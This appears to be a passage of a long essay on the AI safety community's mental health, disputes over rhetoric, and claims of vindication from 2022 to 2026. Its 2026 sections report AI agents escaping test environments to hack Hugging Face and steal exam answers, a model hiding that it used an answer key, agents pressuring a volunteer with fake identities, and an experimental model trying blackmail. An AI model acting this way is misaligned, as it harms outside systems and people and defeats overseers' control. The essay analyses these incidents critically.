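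Somebody objected that academics are badly paid and insecure while AI safety has plenty of money, so similar levels of distress in the two fields would suggest that the subject of AI safety is itself harmful. The commenter replied that the money doesn't give everyone a stable job. Among 647 people who had completed safety or governance fellowships, 21.5 percent had done more than one. Five months after an extended MATS programme ended, a third of one group of 18 were doing independent research and about 17 percent were unemployed. These figures weaken the objection, but the MATS group was tiny, and nobody has compared burnout among people with secure and insecure jobs in the field.

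A LessWrong commenter who discussed burnout with Salamon blamed employers more than beliefs. In the cases the commenter recalled, people had faced heavy expectations with little power, management or money, or had acted on promises of support that turned out to be false. Other complaints have nothing to do with overwork. Sonia Joseph, for example, objected to how men in the Bay Area scene treated young women.

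The belief that everyone may soon die could also distress people who feel no duty to prevent it. Greenberg found that 22 percent of his respondents struggled with fear of death. A reader who thinks the danger is real but sees no way to help might be just as frightened as a researcher who feels responsible for preventing it. To separate the causes, a survey would have to measure felt responsibility, expected danger and job security in the same people and follow them for several years.

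### Advice on guilt and emergencies

Soares asked readers in "On Caring" to accept a moral demand with no natural limit. In "Replacing Guilt", a series of essays he began in 2015, he tried to show how someone could care that much without constantly feeling that they had failed. He argued that guilt is useful as a threat. If the prospect of guilt stops someone from breaking a promise, the threat has worked and they never have to feel guilty. When someone feels guilty every evening, the threat has stopped working, and Soares advised them to look for the reason the behaviour continues instead of punishing themselves again.

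He also advised readers to stop doing things because they "should" and ask what they want to protect or change. This removes the idea of an obligation that nobody could meet, but the problem remains just as large. Someone who badly wants to save the world may still work until they collapse, even if they feel no guilt about sleeping.

Salamon dealt with that danger in a 2022 essay about what people should change in an emergency. The answer depends on how long the emergency will last and whether you know what to do. Skipping sleep makes sense the night before a deadline, but it makes you worse at a task that takes years. If your house is on fire, you can drop everything else and get out. Nobody has such clear instructions for AI, so people need spare time to notice mistakes and think of new ideas, and they should be careful about giving up habits whose value they don't fully understand.

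An organiser for PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that freaking out about extinction doesn't help. Some people, the organiser wrote, refuse to live normally because they half believe that constant alarm is a way of fighting the danger. They lose patience with protests, which grow slowly and require cooperation, and hope that one video will change everything. Others tell themselves that they only have to last three years, because by then they will have won or be dead. One reader asked whether this meant giving up on scenarios where AI becomes dangerous within three years. The organiser answered that if nothing useful could work in that time, people should work on things that take longer.

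Greenberg called guilt "dirty fuel", a phrase he borrowed from Stephen Zerfas. Guilt often gets results, which makes people afraid to give it up, but it does a lot of psychological harm. He suggested first trying other motives, such as working with a friend, on small tasks. He also asked Rodriguez to imagine a dial that controlled her fear, and she said she would turn it far down, though not to zero. In a summary of the interview, Rodriguez (2026) reported that some survey respondents had found that starting concrete work made them less anxious. If that is common, the part of heroic responsibility that pushes people to act may be good for them, because they might otherwise just dread what is coming.

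Therapy may need adjusting for this group. Therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for a fear, but Greenberg thought this was useless for people who had studied AI risk carefully and still found it alarming. Even so, 93 percent of respondents to the 2023 survey said they could accept help from a therapist unfamiliar with effective altruism, though over half would have liked one who knew it.

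There is little evidence on which of these remedies work. Rethink Wellbeing, a charity that runs peer-led therapy groups, estimates that its programme may give participants four to eight extra productive hours a week. It bases this estimate on earlier groups of altruists in general, not AI safety workers.

### Is the ideal's record bad?

The critic who imagined 100 people attempting the same problem was replying to a talk to organisers of university groups about taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process. The speaker wanted effective altruists to reclaim heroic responsibility, with firm rules against violence and fraud, and to support it with meditation and compassion rather than guilt.

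The critic thought the ideal of heroic responsibility had quite a bad record, even without counting FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in 2022 after taking its customers' money. The critic said that people who adopt the ideal cut corners because everything seems urgent, leave useful jobs that won't solve the whole problem, and undervalue management and maintenance because the benefits are hard to describe.

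The speaker answered that people do far more harm by taking too little responsibility than by taking too much, and that this harm is harder to see. Billionaires could do much more about poverty, for example, and most people never question how farms treat animals. The speaker had never met anyone who left a valuable job because it would not solve everything. The speaker named Oskar Schindler and Chiune Sugihara as examples of heroic responsibility working well. Sugihara, a Japanese diplomat in Lithuania, issued thousands of visas to Jewish refugees in 1940 against his government's instructions.

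Another participant thought the people who had done the most good, such as Petrov and those who eradicated smallpox, were persistent and cooperative rather than reckless. The speaker disagreed about Petrov, who had to decide quickly and could easily have told himself that his job was only to pass on the warning.

Neither side counted the cases it left out. Schindler and Sugihara are famous because they succeeded, and a fair record would also include people who took on an enormous duty and achieved nothing. The critic's list may instead include too many cases, since nobody has checked how many of the people who cut corners were following this ideal. The two sides were also partly answering different questions. The critic accepted that the world would be better if more people thought like effective altruists, and was only advising those who already do. That advice seems sensible for them, because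 someone who already works every weekend is unlikely to need a stronger sense of duty.

The best argument that the ideal is good for people is that having a purpose protects them. In its post, the Centre for Effective Altruism says that community and a sense of purpose usually benefit mental health, and that shared goals give people a reason to help one another succeed. It also says that choosing one cause can be freeing, because it gives people permission to leave other problems alone. Rodriguez remembered an initial high when she became convinced that the world faced enormous dangers that few people took seriously. Greenberg explained that people are drawn to special knowledge that seems to matter for the fate of the world.

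This fits the 2022 survey, in which most respondents reported no harm. It also suggests that the same story could help someone at first and exhaust them later. But people can have a sense of purpose without heroic responsibility. A nurse or a fellowship organiser, for example, can find their work meaningful without believing they are responsible for every failure in the system.

### Violence and the argument over rhetoric

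Two sets of events have raised the question of whether such beliefs can lead to violence. The first involves the Zizians, a small group around a blogger known as Ziz. They broke with the rationalist community because they considered it corrupt. In 2019 several masked members handed out pamphlets against MIRI and CFAR at a CFAR event, where police arrested them. Taylor wrote in 2021 that the group seemed to attract people with an intense fear of doing wrong and did nothing to ease it.

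American authorities have since linked people associated with the group to several killings, including those of a landlord in California and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. The landlord was in a dispute with members over rent, and the agent died in a shooting during a traffic stop. Neither man worked on AI, and the circumstances don't suggest that fear of AI was the motive.

The second case has a clearer connection to AI. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reported that officers found a manifesto in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk, and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple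 of years. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation. Within two days police arrested two more people for shooting at the house, but they reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

If the reports are accurate, fear of AI may well have been part of the man's motive. But the reports don't establish what he intended, and what he read and wrote can't show that it caused the attack, because many thousands of people have encountered the same arguments without hurting anyone. The magazine noted that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. It suggested that political organising gives angry people something better to do.

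Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* collected the argument that followed. Altman called the fear of AI justified but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". The policy writer Dean Ball said that campaigners for a halt to AI had repeatedly called him a mass murderer, and that such language always had the potential to cause violence. Yudkowsky replied that society can't let a madman's possible reaction decide what people may say about important matters. The writer Sarah Haider thought people warning about AI had no good option, because they could either play down a risk they believed in or accept that honest warnings carry some danger. She did not blame them for the attack, but thought they discredited themselves by pretending to have nothing to do with it.

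Yudkowsky's reply is a good defence of stating the danger plainly, even when the danger is that everyone might die. But it doesn't answer Ball's complaint, because people can argue that AI could kill people without calling an opponent a mass murderer.

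## Claims of vindication after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2025

Before late 2022, few people outside the field had heard Yudkowsky say that AI might kill everyone. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, and within months journalists and ministers were looking for someone who could tell them whether it was dangerous. Those who had warned about AI early had been working on that question for years. They could also point to ChatGPT itself, since few people had expected a computer to converse so fluently so soon. Its release brought them an audience, but it didn't settle whether a more capable AI would escape human control.

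In 2023, the people best known for warning about AI seldom said outright that events had proved them right. Journalists came closer to saying so, usually by mentioning how long someone had been giving such warnings.

### A question at the White House

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training any model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the signatories were understating the danger.

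In the Time magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to track every specialised AI chip sold, cap the computing power anyone could use, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

He came closest to claiming vindication when he complained about the industry's response to his warnings. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on hearing of the danger, often said that maybe nobody should build such a machine. He called this reaction saner than anything he had heard in 20 years of "trying to get anyone in the industry to take things seriously". He argued only that nobody understood what went on inside GPT-4, not that it had confirmed his views.

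The magazine gave his credentials in a note about him, writing that he had worked on the problem since 2001 and was "widely regarded as a founder of the field". Business Insider likewise introduced him as a researcher who had been warning about the technology for over 20 years. Neither description indicated whether his earlier warnings had been accurate.

The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as a thousand of "the world's smartest people" wanted. She pointed to AI principles that the administration had published in October 2022, before ChatGPT. Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected "literally everyone on Earth" to die unless development stopped, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed, according to the White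 House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She replied that a comprehensive process was in place.

The Independent ran the headline *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023). On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a copy of the article, compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and television hosts dismiss two astronomers' warnings about a comet heading for Earth. The transcript allows a milder reading, because Doocy had phrased his question as a joke and Jean-Pierre had just given a serious answer about the letter. Even so, the community now had video of ridicule at the White House. Another commenter thought things were going a bit better than Yudkowsky had expected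 a month earlier.

The article troubled some members more than the laughter did. One objected that a very prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit to striking other countries, including nuclear powers. Yudkowsky answered in notes he added to the TIME piece over the next two days. He wrote that he meant lawful force by states enforcing a treaty, and that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He also said he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

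### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in spring 2023, aged 75. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, Fortune (2023) reported on 1 May. He became the most famous insider warner, someone whose warning carries weight because they have worked at an AI company.

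Hinton also made one of the clearest concessions to the early warners. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* reported him saying that "a few people" had believed AI could become smarter than humans, while most, including him, had thought it was "way off". An admission from someone who had disagreed with the warners is better evidence than their own claim to have been right. But his concession was about the pace of progress, and he did not name the few or suggest that governments should consult them. In the same interview he worried about fake images, lost jobs and people who would use AI to do harm. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reported his concern that companies were racing one another with little regulation.

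On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories' qualifications at length but does not mention who had warned first. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the standard AI textbook's authors, three Turing Award winners and the two most cited computer scientists. Yudkowsky and Soares also signed, though they later called the sentence a severe understatement.

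Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, did respond to the old ridicule. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, quotes him describing the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. Hendrycks said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". This fits Karnofsky's conclusion years earlier that researchers' silence was weak evidence of what they thought. Hendrycks left policies out of the statement because he expected 30 proposals to dilute the message. People who disagreed about policy could therefore all sign it, but it gave ministers who agreed with it no guidance on what to do.

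The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the suspicion that the statement was a marketing ploy. Executives could gain from the idea that their product is powerful enough to end the world. But the suspicion fits poorly with Hinton, who had just quit his job, and only slightly better with university professors such as Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner.

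Yudkowsky, Hinton and Altman had different claims to credibility that spring. Yudkowsky's two decades of warnings showed that he was not following a fashion. Hinton's prizes made it hard to dismiss him as someone who had read too much science fiction, although nobody is an established expert on machines that don't exist yet. Altman knew what his company could build next, but he also had a stake in how governments would regulate it. A politician with little time had good reason to rely on scientists such as Hinton, whose standing did not depend on the AI safety community's account of its own past.

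### From the statement to Bletchley Park

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, relied on experts' warnings about AI. He met the heads of the three leading laboratories on 24 May, and two weeks later announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October he quoted the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, attributing it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts. He then told the public not to lose sleep over the risk, since some experts thought it might never materialise.

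The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test such models, and the participants backed an international report on the science, led by Bengio.

This is the clearest case from 2023 of a warning preceding a change in policy, because a head of government cited the warning when explaining his actions. However, Sunak cited the signatories' expertise and did not say that anyone had been right early. Many of the signatories had come to the subject late. He also acted because he wanted Britain to become the home of AI safety regulation and of a growing industry. The early warners still contributed indirectly, by spending years developing the arguments that the scientists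 now endorsed.

Other causes explain more of what happened in Washington. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and learned that software could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. The administration had been working on AI policy since before ChatGPT, as press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre repeatedly told Fox News reporter Peter Doocy. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

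Funding may also help explain the warners' influence. In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told him the network was turning lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as biased software, to speculative catastrophes. They also feared that the licensing rules some of its members favoured would protect the leading companies, including Anthropic, which had close ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon said it did not tell its fellows which policies to support.

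The arrangement was not unusual, since Congress has few technical staff and has long taken fellows paid by outside bodies. The report does show that people who shared the warners' concerns could reach lawmakers through an ordinary staffing programme. As advisers, they could draft a senator's weekly briefing without having to persuade anyone that Yudkowsky was right in 2001. A fellow's presence in an office does not show that a senator voted differently.

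### The complaint about crying wolf

Some people in the field found the sudden attention worrying. In June 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies existential risk, posted "A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage" on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was glad the public was taking the subject seriously but feared the attention had come too early. News reports gave many people the impression that catastrophe was only a few years away. If those years passed quietly, he argued, the public might decide that the warners had cried wolf and be less likely to respond when the danger was real.

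One reader replied that campaigners against nuclear war had held the public's attention since the 1960s though no nuclear war had happened, and that climate campaigners had done so since the 1990s though the worst predictions had not come true. But those campaigns are well known because they lasted, so they can't show how often false alarms end a movement. The reader asked for a more systematic history.

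By the end of 2024, people commonly complained that warnings about AI had not come true. At The New York Times' DealBook Summit that December, moderator Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount the warnings because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Venture capitalist Sarah Guo said at the same event that people had once feared trains and electricity in the same way.

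A detailed answer appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum the following month. Its writer looked for past panics about the end of the world and found few. Victorian doctors had speculated that train motion could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had feared overhead electric cables after several fatal accidents, but neither group expected humanity to die out. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it created a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Leading physicists agreed that it was safe. The writer looked for similar reassurance about AI and found that many leading experts were worried too.

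The best of these comparisons is with the year 2000, when people feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail. Little went wrong, partly because programmers had spent more than a decade fixing the problem. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the reason may therefore be that people heeded the warning, but nobody can say that about AI until someone has done the equivalent work.

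The writer tested Roose's version of the complaint by asking on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since failed, and received none. The test was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the writer's followers mostly shared the writer's views. It did turn up some embarrassing positions. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, had proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10^23 operations, when companies had already released larger models without disaster. StopAI, a protest group, had reportedly claimed that models above that size risked causing human extinction.

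The writer's main defence was that proposing a precaution is different from predicting a disaster. This is right, just as buying fire insurance is different from predicting a fire. But the defence doesn't fully cover Yudkowsky, who says that disaster is the obvious result of building superhuman AI and declines to say when anyone will build it. Critics can fairly complain that he has made it impossible to catch him in a failed prediction. The writer admitted to having no solution but, to avoid the same charge, accepted that it would be fair to say the community cried wolf if no AI capable of overpowering humanity appears within ten years.

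Some replies were less forgiving. A researcher complained that a popular Twitter account had made one of his team's experiments sound as if an AI had tried to escape in the real world. Another commenter argued that people can mislead without making a false prediction, by describing a frightening test but leaving out how researchers had set it up.

### A forecast as a credential

Unlike Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo had a detailed forecast with dates that anyone could check. He wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for a workshop while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He imagined 2022 in detail, then imagined 2023 as if that had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He complained that most stories about the future start from the ending the author wants. He expected reality to depart from his story quickly, and he challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce an equally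 detailed story of their own from 2021.

In his story, the chatbots of 2022 are fun but erratic. In 2023 the hype is "insane" and the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The United States and China fight over chips in 2024, while AI-written propaganda spreads. By 2025 companies care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before they answer. In 2026 AI assistants finally do useful work, and investors go crazy over them.

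Kokotajlo also imagined researchers contriving tests in which some AIs press a "kill all humans" button. Hardly anyone in the story is shocked, because other contrived tests give the opposite result. He planned to continue until the story ended in extinction, utopia or something else, but he published only the years up to 2026, so the forecast that made his name contains no AI takeover.

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team about a year later. Scott Alexander, who helped write and publicise *AI 2027*, presents the hiring as a sign that the company had noticed how well the forecast was doing, in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to write the sequel.

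When the sequel came out in April 2025, its authors cited the earlier forecast as a reason to read it. A summary that Manuel, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, copied from the scenario's website lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario, along with trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. Alexander opened his post with the 2021 forecast and declared of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right." He immediately acknowledged some errors: the United States had restricted chip exports in 2022, not 2024; an AI had matched people at the board game Diplomacy three years ahead of Kokotajlo's date; and the flood of propaganda had not arrived. Alexander then cited the records of Kokotajlo's colleagues. Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting contest run by the research organisation RAND, and Jonas Vollmer's investment firm had bought into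 Anthropic early.

Others also presented Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast as a credential. Rodriguez played her podcast audience a video in which 80,000 Hours introduced him by citing it. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat gave him a prophet's title in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025).

Kokotajlo's forecast was a good credential because he had published it before anyone could know the answers. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) judged 19 of its 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 completely right. When Collier asked how he had done it, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo said he had worked out the obvious next steps for existing technology and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. A LessWrong reader wondered whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found his story fairly ordinary. If so, his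 circle deserves part of the credit.

The AI Futures Project also accepted a bet comparing *AI 2027* with the 2021 forecast. If judges decide in April 2028 that *AI 2027* has been at least as accurate, the researcher Jan Kulveit pays the team $800. Otherwise, the team pays him $100. The team should expect to profit if it has more than a one in nine chance of winning. But the member who announced the bet, in the project's report on *AI 2027*'s first weeks, disagreed with Kokotajlo about taking it and thought they were "basically giving money away" to Kulveit.

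People listen to forecasters with good records, but a good record doesn't refute objections to a new forecast. Steve Newman, a software engineer, pointed out that the scenario needs AI research to become about 250 times faster, so a single stage that is hard to speed up could keep it from happening. Another critic found that the team's model of progress would predict human-level AI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The team conceded that this part of the model was "quick-and-dirty", but said that the critic was stretching it too far and that a second model had influenced its dates more.

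### What officials did with *AI 2027*

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* used it to support a request that the government audit the most advanced models for threats to national security. The centre was a friendly audience, since Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, used to run it. When the scenario's authors appeared on a podcast for national security lawyers, the Lawfare host said some readers had admired its clarity and others had "raised an eyebrow or two".

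Its most important reader was JD Vance, the American vice president, as Axios' *First look* (2026) also noted. He mentioned it in a May 2025 interview with Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not do the same.

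On LessWrong, one reader took this to mean that the scenario had failed completely, since Vance still saw AI as an arms race. Another thought it remarkable that a single piece of writing had led a vice president to discuss a pause at all. Both readings fit what Vance said, but the administration did not change course. In July it published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race".

Congress had shown even less interest earlier that May, when Altman and three other technology executives testified before a Senate committee. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk and none of extinction. Senator Tim Sheehy joked that knowing the witnesses were in charge helped him sleep when he worried about the Terminator films, then asked each of them to say in five words or less what the government should do to win the race.

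In 2023, Altman told senators that a new agency should license powerful models. By 2025, he was saying that making companies get approval before a release would be "disastrous". Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood. Altman's experience of running an AI company gave weight to his advice both times.

The mood was different at a House hearing in late June, where Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a rogue AI army, according to Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asking whether a country might lose control of its own AI, and Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, saying the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought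 up the experiment in which Anthropic's model had tried blackmail. In these exchanges, members responded to new experiments and to the witnesses, and nobody appealed to the warners' long record.

Days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Many people in AI safety had opposed the ban because it would have blocked state safety rules while Congress passed none of its own. But their warnings probably had little effect on the vote. Republican governors such as Sarah Huckabee Sanders wanted to keep their states' powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove the ban, was concerned about children and musicians.

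### Reviewers and the long record

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said that governments would pass strong enough laws only if policymakers understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, "including their children". In the meantime, it asked policymakers to build an "off-switch", the ability to shut down AI development if they later decided to. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* took the same message to the public in September 2025.

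Some reviewers counted Yudkowsky and Soares's history in the field in their favour. The reviewer for Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, called them AI scientists with "serious credentials" and noted that Yudkowsky was among the earliest to work on alignment. He found their book tedious in places but extremely important. But he dismissed their hope for an international agreement as wishful thinking, because countries like the United States had already put innovation ahead of safeguards.

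The New York Times called Yudkowsky "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom" in the headline of a profile that month. In her review for Asterisk, Clara Collier counted the authors' long record against them. She thought that they had failed to update their views as AI developed, and that their case still relied on ideas from before deep learning. Their defenders could reply that this consistency is no fault, because the central problem, giving a machine goals its makers can trust, is as unsolved as it was in 2001.

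## Vindication claims and policy advocacy in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity exam. Nobody had asked them to do this. ChatGPT had shown that AI could become capable sooner than most people expected, but the break-in was closer to what people who warned about AI early on had feared, because the agents did something their makers did not want.

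### What the break-in confirmed

Scott Alexander made the most detailed case that the break-in fits old predictions, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He began with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible follows its instructions and kills everyone by turning the whole world into paperclips. Alexander wrote that for about five years many people had thought this story out of date, because chatbots seemed to have no goals and only imitated human writing. *AI 2027* had argued that this was temporary, because companies wanted AI that could finish long tasks and would train it to succeed at coding and hacking, which would give it goals tied to success. Alexander called the break-in a textbook example, because agents trying to pass an exam went to lengths that nobody had intended.

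Alexander also listed mitigating facts. The exam was about hacking, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails and may have set up the test environment badly, and AI models had been cheating on tests for years. Some people said the agents had only followed instructions, and he answered that misalignment was always going to look like that. To show that an AI can know it is breaking the rules, he cited an earlier case at Anthropic in which the model Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test. Researchers using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words saw Mythos planning how to hide what it had done.

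This is a strong argument against people who said that language models can't pursue goals. It is weaker against people who expected agents to misbehave but also expected companies to bring them under control. Suppose a reader in June 2026 thought there was a 20 percent chance that models have no real goals, a 60 percent chance that agents will misbehave but stay controllable, and a 20 percent chance that they will eventually escape control for good. Suppose also that a break-in like this one had a 5 percent chance of happening if the first view was right, and a 60 percent chance if either of the others was. After the news, the reader should lower the chance that models have no real goals to about 2 percent, but raise the chance of permanent loss of control only to about 24 percent. Even if that last view had made the break-in 80 percent likely, its chance would rise only to about 30 percent.

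The economist Tyler Cowen took the limited damage as a reason to worry less. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that a patient diagnosed with cancer should not relax because the first symptom is a mild cough. He argued that the incident had settled whether AI would ever hack people on its own, and that people already knew that hacking does harm and that AI keeps improving. His argument seems right about hacking, but doctors know how cancer progresses from millions of cases, and there is no such record of AI progressing from stealing exam answers to overpowering a government.

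In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a much broader claim by a commentator called Celeste, who thought readers should take seriously that "the people who predicted all this will continue to be right". This is the last part of the prophet narrative, and it would be sound if the warners' past and remaining predictions came from the same understanding. That understanding may be the one in Yudkowsky's comment on the break-in, where he argued that an AI trained on marks from a fallible examiner will do best by aiming at the examiner's mistakes. If the official answer might be wrong, stealing the answer sheet is safer than solving the problem. This explains why the agents attacked systems that were harder to crack than the exam itself, and it would apply to more capable models too. The argument does not establish how far a model will go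 or whether its makers will catch it.

Other people suspected a publicity stunt. Zvi thought this absurd, because OpenAI had described the event dryly, as a security failure, and Hugging Face would have had to join in the deception. Alexander added that a company would hardly invent an incident that made it stop training a model. Both are convincing arguments that the break-in happened, but they don't show that OpenAI deserves much credit for honesty, since Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the police when OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible.

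### Two reviews of the evidence

The Institute for Security and Technology, a security policy think tank, made a vindication claim in the title of *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The claim had more support than most. In spring 2025 the institute ran exercises in which participants had to respond to a loss of control at an AI laboratory, and in February 2026 it published a list of warning signs and a severity scale from Level 0 to Level 5. It could therefore judge the summer's events against a standard it had already set.

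Its analysts looked at three sets of incidents. At Hugging Face, the agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' live systems. In one, the model reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet connection was real, decided the connection was fake, and carried on. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions in its own tests. In the worst, an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

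The analysts rated all this Level 2 and complained that other commentary had been either very alarmist or too dismissive. They noted that the agents seemed to have no goal beyond finishing their tasks, or appearing to finish them. Each case also required weakened safeguards, no live monitoring and some route to the internet. A reader who saw only the title would expect something much worse than the text describes. Others might dispute the rating, because Level 2 requires behaviour outside testing, and these agents were all taking tests when they attacked real systems.

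Yudkowsky and colleagues published their own review, "One Year Closer", on 16 September, a year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. It recaps the year and considers how the book has aged and what to do next. The recap covers agents that could do hours of a programmer's work, Anthropic's discovery in March that Mythos could hack like a nation state, and OpenAI's agents, which broke loose inside the company in May, spread online in June and attacked other companies in July. It also repeats the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of several secret AI "civilizations" that arose and were wiped out over the summer.

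The recap makes the book's story of an AI escaping from a laboratory seem less fanciful, and anyone who had called such an escape impossible should concede the point. But the book's title is a conditional prediction about superhuman AI, which nobody had built. The year's events could support steps in the argument, such as the claim that training produces behaviour nobody asked for, without testing whether the conclusion follows. The word "civilizations" also adds persuasive force, though agents that share a message board and urge one another to obey the group are alarming enough when described more plainly.

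In an open letter released on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,000 employees of the leading laboratories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed. Alexander congratulated Yudkowsky on the letter. He had once called Yudkowsky's campaign for a halt a crazy long-term gamble, but now said it had "gone mainstream too", though he admitted that this might have happened without Yudkowsky. Soares thought the letter was too little, too late, and Alexander urged him to accept a win.

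In September Soares made a similar claim himself in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. He wrote that a slightly weaker version of his view, that rushing to superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction, had gone mainstream among AI researchers. The evidence for this was weaker than the evidence for the break-in. Some employees had publicly stated this view, but the letter contained no such number, and people who sign letters or resign are not a representative sample. Even if most researchers agreed, their opinion would be weaker vindication than events that bore out his view.

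### Bills before and after the break-in

Some of the legislation that people later connected with the break-in was already under way. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft in June that would have made developers of the most advanced AI hire licensed outside auditors. The draft would also have barred states for three years from passing their own laws on AI development, a provision that split the AI safety community. Trump had just signed an order setting up voluntary testing of new models.

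The order of events in 2026 helps to separate what the break-in changed from what was coming anyway:

| Date | Step | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| June | Obernolte and Trahan's draft; Trump's order on voluntary testing | Before the break-in |
| 23 July | Bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI; Obernolte's revised bill | Two days after OpenAI's disclosure |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | A week after the disclosure |
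| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce a ban on superintelligence | Five days before Coxon resigned |
| 9–11 September | Dozens of members of Congress call for action | Days after Coxon resigned |

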